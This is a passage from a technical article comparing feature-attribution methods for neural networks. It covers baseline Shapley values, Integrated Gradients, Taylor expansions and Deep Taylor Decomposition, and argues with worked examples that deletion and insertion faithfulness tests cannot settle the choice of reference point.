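|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley value | −4.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | −4.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Taylor expansion at the reference | −4 | 6 | 2 |

The scores differ by 1, so the Taylor expansion violates completeness. The other two methods agree exactly, although the function isn't linear.

### Sums and products

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) identifies two kinds of nonlinear function on which baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients always agree.

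Additive functions are one nonlinear case where Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree if they share a reference point. In such a function, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, each term depends on a single feature and may curve in any way, as long as it has a slope almost everywhere. The slope for feature $i$ depends only on $x_i$, so the feature contributes $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$ along any path from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$. A first-order Taylor expansion at the reference can give a different attribution. For $x^2$ with a reference of 1 and an input of 3, the output rises by 8, but the slope at the reference is 2, so the expansion attributes only 4.

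The other is a product of distinct features, $f(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d$. The slope for feature $j$ is the product of the other features. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the diagonal, each of these has the value $(1 - \alpha)x'_i + \alpha x_i$. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every set $S$ of other features:

$$\prod_{i \neq j} \bigl[(1 - \alpha)x'_i + \alpha x_i\bigr] = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \alpha^{|S|} (1 - \alpha)^{d - 1 - |S|} \prod_{i \in S} x_i \prod_{i \notin S \cup \{j\}} x'_i.$$

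Integrated Gradients averages this over $\alpha$, and a standard integral supplies the weight of each term:

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^{|S|} (1 - \alpha)^{d - 1 - |S|}\, d\alpha = \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}.$$

This is the fraction in the Shapley formula. The remaining two products, multiplied by $x_j - x'_j$, are the change in output when feature $j$ switches after the features in $S$. The two methods therefore sum the same terms with the same weights.

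More intuitively, suppose each feature switches at a random time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in random order, as in the Shapley value. At time $\alpha$, each feature other than $j$ has switched with probability $\alpha$, so its average value is its value on the diagonal. Because the features switch independently, the average of a product of their values is the product of their averages. The average slope with respect to feature $j$ is therefore the same as the slope on the diagonal.

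Both methods are linear, so they also agree on any weighted sum of additive terms and products of distinct features, such as the lender's score with the extra term.

### Powers and maxima

The argument from random switching fails for $x_1 x_2^2$ because the average of a square isn't the square of the average. Let both features go from 0 to 1. At time $\alpha$, $x_2^2$ averages $\alpha$ under random switching but equals $\alpha^2$ on the diagonal. Averaging over time gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1/2 under random switching and 1/3 on the diagonal, so baseline Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2) and Integrated Gradients gives (1/3, 2/3).

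From the general formulas that Feng and colleagues derive for this function, the two attributions of $x_1$ differ by

$$\tfrac{1}{6}(x_1 - x'_1)(x_2 - x'_2)^2.$$

Halving the distance to the reference in both features reduces the disagreement to an eighth. A nearby reference can therefore make the methods' attributions nearly equal even when the function curves everywhere.

For a product of powers with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides the output among the features in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider $x_1^{100} x_2$ with both features equal to 2. Integrated Gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to $x_1$, and the Shapley value attributes half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive given the structure of the function.

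But the exponents can depend on how the dataset represents a quantity. Kinetic energy is proportional to mass times the square of speed. From a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes a third of the energy to mass and two thirds to speed. If the dataset contains the squared speed instead, the model is a product of two features and each receives half. The Shapley value is half for each feature in both cases, because it uses only the outputs at the corners, and relabelling a feature's values doesn't change those outputs. Integrated Gradients attributions stay the same only under changes of unit and zero point.

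Neural networks often compute maxima, and the methods can disagree much more on these functions. One example is $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 0.9) with a reference of zero. If $x_1$ switches from its reference value to its input value first, it adds 1 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ switches first, it adds 0.9 and $x_1$ adds the remaining 0.1. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of (0.55, 0.45). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the reference to the input. Along this line $x_1$ is the larger feature, so only $x_1$ has a nonzero gradient and the attributions are (1, 0).

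Integrating along the line shows that Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ its full value for this function when $x_1 > x_2$. Feng and colleagues instead print the condition $x_1 + x_2 > 0$. If that condition applied to both features, they would receive 0.9 and 1 at (0.9, 1), which add up to 1.9, although the output is 1.

Moving the input from (1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1) transfers all the credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$ under Integrated Gradients, while the Shapley values only swap, from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55). At (1, 1), the whole path lies on the kink, where the gradient doesn't exist, so Integrated Gradients is undefined, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out. They also prove that such cases are exceptional, in that Integrated Gradients on a ReLU network is the limit of its results on smooth approximations of the network whenever no stretch of the path lies on a kink.

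### Interaction terms

In all these examples, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients disagree about the same part of the output. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, show that methods based on removing features, including Shapley values, amount to splitting the model into parts for single features and parts for groups, then dividing those parts among the features. With two features and a fixed reference, the parts are

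$$g_1 = v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset), \qquad g_2 = v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset),$$
$$g_{12} = v(\{1, 2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

The terms $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the effects of switching one feature alone, and the interaction $g_{12}$ is the rest of the change when both are switched. As functions of the input, $g_1$ depends only on $x_1$ and $g_2$ only on $x_2$, so any method with completeness, linearity and the dummy property must give all of $g_1$ to $x_1$ and all of $g_2$ to $x_2$. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both have these properties, so with a shared reference they can differ only in how they divide $g_{12}$.

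| Function and input, from a reference of zero | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Interaction | Shapley division | IG division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $x_1 x_2^2$ at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.45, −0.45 | 0, −0.9 |

The interaction in the last row is negative because the two features' effects overlap. Either feature alone would raise the maximum to at least 0.9. The Shapley value subtracts half of the overlap from each feature's effect, while Integrated Gradients subtracts all of it from the smaller feature's effect.

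Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, reach the same conclusion using higher-order Taylor expansions and rewrite fourteen attribution methods in this form. Terms with only $x_i$ clearly belong to that feature. Terms with both $x_i$ and $x_j$ should go only to those two features, but the expansion doesn't determine how much each one gets.

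Deng and colleagues note that ReLU networks lack the necessary derivatives, and suggest a smooth approximation. Around any point away from the network's kinks, a Taylor expansion has no second-order terms, so it misses interactions that can occur over the distance between reference and input. Over that distance, changing one feature can determine whether another has any effect.

### Properties that separate the two methods

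The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy property, so these properties can't settle how to divide an interaction. Both also satisfy what Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call non-decreasing positivity, which means that no attribution is negative if the output never falls as features move from the reference towards the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, on smooth functions, any method with these four properties is an average over paths on which no feature moves back towards the reference. The Shapley value averages over the $d!$ paths that change one feature at a time, while Integrated Gradients uses only the straight line from the reference to the input. On a linear function, all such paths give the same attributions.

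Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found a gap in Sundararajan and colleagues' proof that the straight line from reference to input is the only single path that treats interchangeable features alike. A path that is straight when two such features have equal values and equal reference values, but bends in all other cases, also treats them alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by also requiring affine scale invariance, which means that changing units doesn't change the attributions. The path must then have the same shape for every input and reference, so it can't bend only in some cases.

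The diagonal is still the preferred path only if the method has to use a single path. To choose between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, an analyst needs a property that only one of them has. Sundararajan and Najmi used proportionality to characterise Integrated Gradients and used demand monotonicity to characterise baseline Shapley values. A simple example supports each property.

Suppose two investors put in amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the return is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, so only money above a threshold of 2 earns anything. If they invest 1 and 2, the return is 1. Neither would have earned anything alone, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, although one invested twice as much. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), and the total passes the threshold two thirds of the way along. The slope with respect to each amount is 1 for the remaining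 third, so the attributions are (0.33, 0.67). Proportionality requires this result, because the return depends only on the total.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality makes more sense for sharing money than for explaining models, whose features may be different kinds of quantity. They offer another property, symmetric monotonicity. If the slope for one feature is nowhere greater than the slope for another, its attribution per unit of change shouldn't be greater. In the investment example the two slopes are equal everywhere, so every unit of money should earn the same. Integrated Gradients gives both investors 0.33 per unit, while the Shapley value gives one 0.5 and the other 0.25.

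The case for the Shapley value is clearest for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. With $x_2 = 1$ and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all of the output to $x_1$ when $x_1 = 0.9$. When $x_1$ rises to 1.1, the output rises from 0.9 to 1, but the attribution of $x_1$ falls from 0.9 to 0. This violates demand monotonicity, because the minimum never decreases when a feature rises. The Shapley value of $x_1$ rises from 0.45 to 0.5 over the same change.

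An analyst who finds that drop unacceptable in an explanation has a reason to use the Shapley value, while one who wants equal slopes to get equal credit has a reason to use Integrated Gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely, and mention that no cost-sharing method can have all the desirable properties at once. None of these properties involves a choice of $x'$, so analysts who agree on the reference can still disagree about the method.

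### One neuron and three methods

DTD becomes easier to compare with the other methods on a single ReLU neuron. The paper *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* takes such a neuron, with a constant that is zero or negative, and observes that it is linear on its "active set", the inputs for which its output is positive. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

at (1, 1), where the output is 2.

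The neuron outputs 0, 1, 0 and 2 at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With a reference of zero, the first feature adds 1 if it switches first and 2 if it switches second, so the Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5). Along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the neuron is off for the first third and then has slopes of 2 and 1 in the two features. Integrated Gradients multiplies these slopes by 2/3, which gives (1.33, 0.67). A Taylor expansion at zero gives nothing to either feature, because the neuron is flat there. DTD instead expands at a root, and the root nearest to (1, 1), which is (0.2, 0.6), gives (1.6, 0.4).

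These three attributions are for the same neuron, but they use two different reference points. The table separates the effect of the reference point from the effect of the method.

| Reference point | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients | Taylor expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, (0, 0) | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.33, 0.67 | 0, 0 |
| Nearest root, (0.2, 0.6) | 1.6, 0.4 | 1.6, 0.4 | 1.6, 0.4 |
| Root towards the origin, (0.33, 0.33) | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.33, 0.67 |

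At the roots, the Taylor expansion uses the slopes on the active side of the kink, as DTD does. With (1/3, 1/3) as the reference point, the mixed corners (1, 1/3) and (1/3, 1) have outputs of 4/3 and 2/3. The first feature adds 4/3 in both orderings, so there is no interaction to divide. With zero as the reference point, there was an interaction of 1, which the Shapley value divided equally and Integrated Gradients divided into 1/3 and 2/3.

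For this neuron, Integrated Gradients gives the same result from zero as from the root (1/3, 1/3), where the neuron switches on. The path from zero passes through that root, and the gradient is zero until it gets there.

### The linear-region condition

A network of ReLU units divides its inputs into linear regions. A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network has one constant gradient, and crossing into another region means that some unit has switched on or off. The second and third rows of the table agree because the whole box between reference and input lies in one such region, if we count its boundary as part of it. On that box the network is a linear function. The condition for agreement is therefore:

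*If the box between $x'$ and $x$ lies within a single linear region, baseline Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and the Taylor expansion at $x'$ all give $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $w$ is the gradient in that region.*

The methods can disagree even when the straight line from the reference to the input stays in one linear region. Consider $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at (2, 1), with the root at zero as the reference. The neuron is on along the whole line, so Integrated Gradients gives (2, −1), as does the Taylor expansion at zero with the gradient taken from the active side. But Shapley values also depend on the output at (0, 1), where the neuron is off. If $x_2$ changes first, the output stays at zero, so $x_2$ contributes nothing. Averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of (1.5, −0.5).

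For a single neuron with a root as the reference, the condition holds exactly when no feature's contribution, $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, is negative. At each corner, the ReLU's input is the sum of the contributions from the features that have switched. If none is negative, every corner is on the active side, and so is the rest of the box. If one is negative, the corner where only that feature has switched is on the inactive side. The three methods therefore agree for any root that gives no feature a negative contribution. The nearest-root, positive-weight and bounded-pixel rules of DTD all choose such roots, since they exclude negative relevance.

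The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The function $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$ is additive, so baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on it even when the box crosses several regions.

In a deep network the condition will rarely hold for a distant reference such as a black image. A photograph with 50,000 pixels gives $2^{50{,}000}$ corners, and every unit in the network would have to keep the same on or off state at all of them. Linear regions also tend to be small, because their number can grow exponentially with the depth of the network, as Sixt and Landgraf note.

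### Networks without constants

Samek and colleagues consider deep ReLU networks without bias terms, where some attribution methods agree without any search for a reference point. Multiplying the input to such a network by a positive number $t$ multiplies the value inside every ReLU by $t$, so no unit switches on or off between the input and zero. The gradient is therefore constant along that line, and Integrated Gradients from zero reduces to the gradient at the input times the input. LRP-0 and a Taylor expansion at a point just short of zero give the same result.

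The function $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which has no constant term, shows that Shapley values can differ from the other two methods even when those two agree. In their overview, Samek and colleagues tick a link to Shapley values for linear models, but not for any of the methods they list for deep ReLU networks.

Integrated Gradients was designed to avoid relying on the gradient at one point, but on these networks the gradient is the same at every point of the path. Samek and colleagues warn that a single gradient of a deep network can be noisy. When they fed the image classifier VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient changed much faster than the prediction. They therefore used a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients in their experiments.

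Adding constants breaks the equality between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. For the neuron $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (1, 1), gradient times input gives (2, 1), which adds up to 3 although the output is 2. Integrated Gradients gives (1.33, 0.67), because the neuron outputs zero for part of the path from (0, 0).

### Whether layered expansions avoid the problem

DTD expands each layer separately because a single Taylor expansion of a deep network works badly. Samek and colleagues, who include several of DTD's designers, give three reasons. A prediction combines effects that hold in a small neighbourhood with effects that hold widely, so there may be no single root from which a linear expansion recovers it. The gradient is also noisy, and a search for a nearby root can end at an adversarial example.

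Sixt and Landgraf argue that working layer by layer doesn't remove these limits. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is guaranteed to be exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, because the gradient can be completely different outside that region. They prove that this restriction also applies to DTD. The region from which a layer may take its roots is never larger than the linear region of the network from that layer to the output.

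Choosing a reference point in the input's own linear region can conflict with wanting the output there to be zero. The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ equals 1 for all $x > 1$, and its only root is at $x = 0$. For the input $x = 2$, the root is in another region, and no expansion within the input's own region can account for the output.

DTD expands a model of each unit's relevance instead of the true relevance. The model treats the relevance as the unit's activation times a constant. Its expansion is exact as long as the root stays on the active side of that unit, which is usually a much larger region than the linear region of the whole network. But the constant stands for everything in the layers above, and Sixt and Landgraf reply that it can be constant only while the network's gradient stays the same. Each step of the calculation is exact under the relevance model, but the error remains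 in the assumption that the layers above don't change.

With roots that stay fixed when the input to a layer changes slightly, DTD reduces to the gradient times $x - \tilde{x}$, or to gradient times input if the root is zero. Sixt and Landgraf's objection that DTD can justify any explanation concerns roots that move. A unit's relevance contains the factor $a - \tilde{a}(a)$, where $a$ is an activation and $\tilde{a}$ its value at the root. The next expansion needs the slope of this factor, which is

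$$1 - \frac{d\tilde{a}}{da}.$$

If the root moves half as fast as the activation, the slope halves, and if it moves twice as fast, the slope reverses sign, even though the network hasn't changed. The positive-weight rule still gives one definite result, but the objection is that DTD doesn't justify preferring that result to another rule's.

They also checked whether the roots of the usual rules lie in the same linear region as the input. Their network had ten inputs and three layers of ten units. Its weights were random, and its biases were zero or negative. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1 and compared the gradient at each input with the gradient at its root. With LRP-$\gamma$ at $\gamma = 1$, the two gradients were equal for only 38.7% of the roots. In 13.85% of cases, the root and the input had the same output, which left no difference to attribute to the inputs.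 None of the four rules they tested kept all its roots in the input's linear region.

Two points in the same region must have equal gradients, but points in different regions can too, so the true proportion may be even lower. The network was untrained, so the result shows that the rules can fail but not how often they fail on networks in use.

### Attributions that ignore the output

With the positive-weight rule, the attributions can also lose their connection to the output being explained. The rule passes only positive shares of relevance down through the layers, and repeated mixing of these shares makes different starting distributions look alike. Suppose each layer has two units, and every unit passes three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one quarter to the other. If all the relevance starts in the left unit, the left and right units hold 0.75 and 0.25 of it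 after one layer and about 0.52 and 0.48 after five. If it all starts in the right unit, they hold about 0.48 and 0.52 after five layers, so a reader could hardly tell from the final attributions which output the method was explaining.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf described this effect in 2020. Arras, Osman and Samek responded in 2022 by testing the rule on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated images of simple objects. They found that the rule highlighted the objects each question was about, and suggested that the problem might become serious only in networks with very many layers.

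Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 explanations of the correct answer with explanations of a wrong answer to the same question, and the two looked the same. When they changed the question instead, the explanations highlighted other objects. They attribute this to the network combining the question with the image features before its final layers, so the highlighting can depend on the question without depending on the answer. The explanations therefore highlighted the right objects, but they would have looked the same if the network's final layers had given the wrong answer.

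Mixing rules reduces the problem. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge that explanations change with the class if researchers apply LRP-0 to the fully connected layers at the top of an image network and the positive-weight rule only to the convolutional layers below, but add that the explanations remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers. A comparison of Integrated Gradients with "DTD" or "LRP" therefore means little unless the researcher names the rule used for each layer.

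### Measured disagreement

Researchers who compare attribution methods on real data often find that the methods rank the features differently. Koenen and Wright credit Krishna and colleagues with naming this the disagreement problem. They repeated Krishna and colleagues' comparison on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States, using three measures: the correlation between two methods' attributions to the same feature across many people, the similarity of their feature rankings for one person, and their agreement on the two most important features.

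The methods' rankings disagreed, but their attributions for each feature were highly correlated, except for those from plain gradients. Koenen and Wright conclude that most of the disagreement comes from how the methods measure effects, including which reference points they use, rather than from differences in quality.

The linear formula shows how both findings can be true. Suppose one analyst explains the lender's original score from a reference of zero and another from the average applicant, (5, 6). Their attributions differ by exactly 10 for income and 6 for tenure for every applicant, so each feature's attributions are perfectly correlated across applicants. But the applicant at (4, 3) gets attributions of (8, 3) from the first analyst and (−2, −3) from the second, so income has the larger absolute attribution in the first explanation and tenure in the second. Under measures based on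 rankings, this counts as a disagreement between methods even if both analysts used the same method.

Feng and colleagues ran two simulations to see how much baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients disagree when they share a reference. They generated 10,000 data points with features spread evenly between −1 and 2, trained a ReLU network on each dataset, and explained 100 predictions using a reference of 0.5 for every feature.

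In one simulation the true function was additive, with five curved terms such as $x_2^3$ and $e^{-2x_3}$. The two methods agree exactly on that function but not on the network, which approximates it without being exactly additive. Feng and colleagues considered the differences small. In the other simulation, the true function had a linear term for each of eight features, plus the product of two features, the larger of two others, the absolute value of a sum, and the term $0.5 x_3 x_4^2$. The methods differ on this function, and the differences for the network were not much larger. Feng and colleagues conclude that users can choose between the methods by convenience, and they favour baseline Shapley values because these also work for decision trees.

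The small differences owe something to the design. No feature was ever more than 1.5 from its reference value. By the formula for $x_1 x_2^2$, the two methods' attributions of $x_3$ on the true function can therefore differ by at most

$$0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times 1.5 \times 1.5^2 \approx 0.28,$$

while the feature's separate linear term alone contributes up to 1.5 in either direction. Feng and colleagues also compared the sizes of the attributions and not the rankings, which a small difference can reverse. Their simulations are good evidence for small tables of data with a reference in the middle. They don't show that the two methods would agree on a photograph measured from a black image, where the box is far larger and the network has many more kinks inside it.

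## Whether faithfulness tests can choose the reference point

Even where the methods agree, an analyst still has to pick a reference, and could try to do so by experiment. If a feature contributed to the output, removing it should change the output. The analyst could therefore calculate attributions from several references and keep those that best match the changes in output when features are removed. Researchers often use such experiments, called faithfulness tests, to compare attribution methods.

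### Deletion and insertion

The two most popular tests are deletion and insertion. A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features by attribution, highest first.
2. Remove the first feature and record the model's output.
3. Remove the next feature as well, record the output again, and continue until no features are left.
4. Add up the recorded outputs.

A low total is good because it means the output fell early. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a high total is good. Researchers often plot the outputs as a curve and report the area under it, which is the same total on a different scale.

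The difficulty is that to remove a feature, the tester has to replace it with another value, as baseline Shapley values do for absent features. In an image, the replacement may be black, the average colour or random noise. This replacement plays the same role as the reference point in an attribution.

### The circularity on a linear function

Let $r$ be the fill-in. If $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, removing feature $i$ lowers the output by

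$$c_i = w_i x_i - w_i r_i = w_i (x_i - r_i),$$

whichever features the tester has already removed. This is the common formula with $r$ as the reference point. If the tester removes the features in the order $u_1, \dots, u_d$, the deletion total is

$$d\, f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d} (d - k + 1)\, c_{u_k}.$$

The drop from the first feature counts $d$ times and the drop from the last counts once, so the total is lowest when the largest drops come first. Attributions measured from $r$ equal these drops, so ranking the features by attribution gives the lowest possible total.

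Take $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ at (2, 1), where the output is 8.

| Fill-in | Drop from $x_1$ | Drop from $x_2$ | Total if $x_1$ goes first | Total if $x_2$ goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| (1.8, −1) | 0.6 | 4 | 7.4 + 3.4 = 10.8 | 4 + 3.4 = 7.4 |

Integrated Gradients gives (6, 2) from zero, which ranks $x_1$ first, and (0.6, 4) from (1.8, −1), which ranks $x_2$ first. Each attribution scores better than the other when its own reference is the fill-in. An analyst who uses the test to choose between these two references will therefore choose whichever one served as the fill-in.

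Insertion leads to the same result. After the tester restores the first $k$ features, the output is $f(r) + c_{u_1} + \dots + c_{u_k}$, so the insertion and deletion totals for any order add up to $d\,[f(x) + f(r)]$. The order with the lowest deletion total therefore has the highest insertion total. With the zero fill-in, for example, removing $x_1$ first gives totals of 2 for deletion and 14 for insertion, and removing $x_2$ first gives 6 and 10.

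A perfect score is also weak evidence for a particular reference, because the test uses only the order of the attributions. With the zero fill-in, every reference with $3x'_1 - 2x'_2 \le 4$ gets a perfect score. The reference (1, 2) is one of these and gives attributions (3, −2), so a perfect score doesn't determine even the sign of the second attribution.

Chen and colleagues' loan experiment was a deletion test of this kind, with the features' means as the fill-in.

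### Rankings that change with the fill-in

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) study this dependence in theory and on image classifiers. They prove that when the model is linear and removed features are set to zero, four methods achieve the lowest deletion total: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the model's outputs over randomly masked copies of the input. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do best if the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature.

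Their conclusion about noise is backwards. The noise averages 1/2, so adding it to a feature changes the output by $+w_i/2$ on average, and the total is lowest when the features with the *smallest* weights come first. For $3x_1 + 2x_2$ at (2, 1), adding noise to $x_1$ first gives average outputs of 9.5 and 10.5, while starting with $x_2$ gives 9 and 10.5. The gradient ranks $x_1$ first, so it gets the worse score. Their main point still holds, because the best ranking does change with the fill-in.

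Picard and colleagues applied over 15 attribution methods to the network ResNet50 on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried 11 fill-ins, including zeros, random colours, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The deletion ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill-in, both for ResNet50 and for a vision transformer, a different type of network. Picard and colleagues warn that someone could choose a fill-in to favour a particular method.

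Insertion rankings were more stable, especially on ResNet50. However, an insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill-in, and on average 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues think the score mostly reflects how quickly an attribution restores an image the network can handle. On a linear function, insertion and deletion depend equally on the fill-in, so the extra stability must come from the network's nonlinear behaviour on unusual images and isn't a reason to trust the rankings.

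Blücher and colleagues proposed in 2024 to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, which made their own rankings more stable. Picard and colleagues repeated this with 12 methods and 10 fill-ins and found that the rankings still changed. Subtraction can't be a general remedy, because in the linear case the insertion and deletion totals have a fixed sum, so their difference ranks attributions exactly as deletion alone does.

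Picard and colleagues want a fill-in to remove information without producing images unlike the training data. None of the 11 fill-ins did both, and those that removed more information produced images less like the training data. ResNet50 often assigned images made only of fill-in to a class with high confidence, so these images weren't neutral inputs.

They propose computing a separate fill-in for each network. An algorithm searches for an image that brings the activations before the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of natural photographs. This fill-in offered a better compromise than the others. The images computed for nine networks looked very different from one another.

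This method also looks for a neutral reference, like Tan's search for the least certain prediction, and it doesn't remove the circularity. If the tester uses the computed image as the fill-in, attributions measured from that image have the advantage. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the search may not find the best image.

### Comparing baselines by score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored several baselines directly in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. Their method, Spectral Integrated Gradients, replaces the straight line from the baseline to the image with a path that adds broad structures before fine details. They compared it with ordinary Integrated Gradients and with Guided Integrated Gradients, which changes the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for 500 ImageNet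 photographs and the ResNet18 network, and higher values are better.

| Method | Black baseline | Average-colour baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The highest-scoring baseline differed by method. It was the blurred image for the method in the first row, the average colour for Guided Integrated Gradients, and black for Spectral Integrated Gradients. On a linear function, the three methods would give identical attributions from the same baseline, so the same baseline would score highest for all three. Because the highest-scoring baselines differ on this network, the score reflects the combination of baseline, path and fill-in, and it can't be used to show that one baseline is right for the photographs or for the network.

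The choice of baseline also affects how much better one method appears than another. Kim and colleagues use black baselines for these three methods in their main comparison. With those baselines, Spectral Integrated Gradients is 0.189 ahead of ordinary Integrated Gradients, but the lead falls to 0.042 when each method uses its own best baseline.

Kim and colleagues point out that their method's score varies least with the baseline, by 0.032 compared with 0.147 for Integrated Gradients, and take this as a sign of robustness. However, a score can stay nearly the same while the attributions change completely.

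Stiller and colleagues compared a baseline of zero with a baseline equal to the input's own average. One of their networks uses a map of a porous material's permeability to predict how fluid flows through it. They drew 10,000 random sets of regions, filled in the rest of the map with the baseline, and measured how well the attributions of each set added up to the resulting change in output, where a score of 1 is perfect. With 64 regions, the median score of Integrated Gradients was 0.904 for the zero baseline and 0.973 for the average. Stiller and colleagues don't consider such differences meaningful, but the two baselines produced very different attribution maps for the same input.

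The scores are similar because each baseline was both the reference for the attributions and the value that replaced the regions removed in the test. On a linear function, attributions from *any* reference would then score exactly 1, since the sum of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ over a set of regions is the change in output that those regions cause. A high score therefore shows that the regions' effects nearly add up, but not that the baseline suits the user's question. The slightly lower score for zero may be due to interactions, because a region with zero permeability blocks the flow, and the effect of blocking one region depends on whether the fluid can go around it.

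### Fill-ins that look like evidence

A fill-in can also resemble one of the things that the network is looking for. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, encountered this with a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They measured a region's relevance by replacing it and recording how the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the flooded area. They tried five replacements:

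- the lowest value in the image;
- the average value of the background;
- a random value typical of the surrounding pixels;
- a patch from another image;
- the region's own pixels in random order.

Water usually gives a weak radar signal, so replacing a region with the lowest value makes it look like water. Background regions seemed more important than water under this replacement, but when the background average was used instead, the result varied from scene to scene and was sometimes reversed.

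Schlegel and Hänsch then used a deletion test to assess which relevance maps were faithful. They first replaced regions with random noise, but the network classified every altered region as water, regardless of what the region had originally shown. They therefore replaced water with the image's average background value and background with its average water value. The score was the overlap between predicted and true water, where 1 is perfect.

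On 44 test images, no replacement was more faithful in general. For maps based on the lowest value, the overlap stayed near 0.8 while the regions ranked most relevant were deleted, and it fell sharply only when the deletion reached the water. Maps based on shuffled pixels seemed faithful on images with small, scattered patches of water, where the overlap averaged about 0.3 over the whole deletion, compared with about 0.7 on images with large areas of water. Schlegel and Hänsch suspect that the good results were partly a coincidence. Shuffling a region with a small patch of water mixes the water with land, so the region may seem relevant only because its boundaries have disappeared.

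They also found that maps ranking water above background generally did better, probably in part because of the fill-in. According to the printed formula, the score counts only predictions inside the area that the network originally marked as water. Turning water into background there lowers the score almost automatically, while changing the background can lower it only indirectly. A map that copied the network's prediction would probably have done well without explaining anything.

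### Fill-ins close to real data

Defenders of deletion tests can reply that these problems come from unrealistic fill-ins. In Schlegel and Hänsch's summary, Blücher and colleagues argued in 2024 that a partly hidden image may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may change because the image is strange, even if the hidden part contained no evidence. Blücher and colleagues therefore measure how confident a model remains in the original class after part of the image is hidden. Unrealistic fill-ins tend to destroy that confidence, while plausible ones preserve it.

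This is a good reason to avoid strange fill-ins, but it doesn't determine which plausible fill-in to use. Suppose $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ again, and both features are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8. At the input (2, 2.5) the output is 11. The tester could replace a removed feature with its mean, or with its expected value given the feature that remains. If only $x_1$ is missing, its expected value is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, and if only $x_2$ is missing, its expected value is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

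| Fill-in | Outputs if $x_1$ goes first | Outputs if $x_2$ goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5, then 0 | 6, then 0 |
| Expected value given the other feature | 11, then 0 | 9.2, then 0 |

With the mean as the fill-in, the better order removes $x_1$ first. With the expected value given the other feature, the better order removes $x_2$ first, because $x_1$ equals its expected value given $x_2$ and removing it alone changes nothing. The marginal Shapley values are (6, 5) and the conditional ones are (4.6, 6.4), so each version scores better with its own fill-in. Both fill-ins come from the data, so using realistic fill-ins still leaves a choice between marginal and conditional attributions, which the test can't settle.

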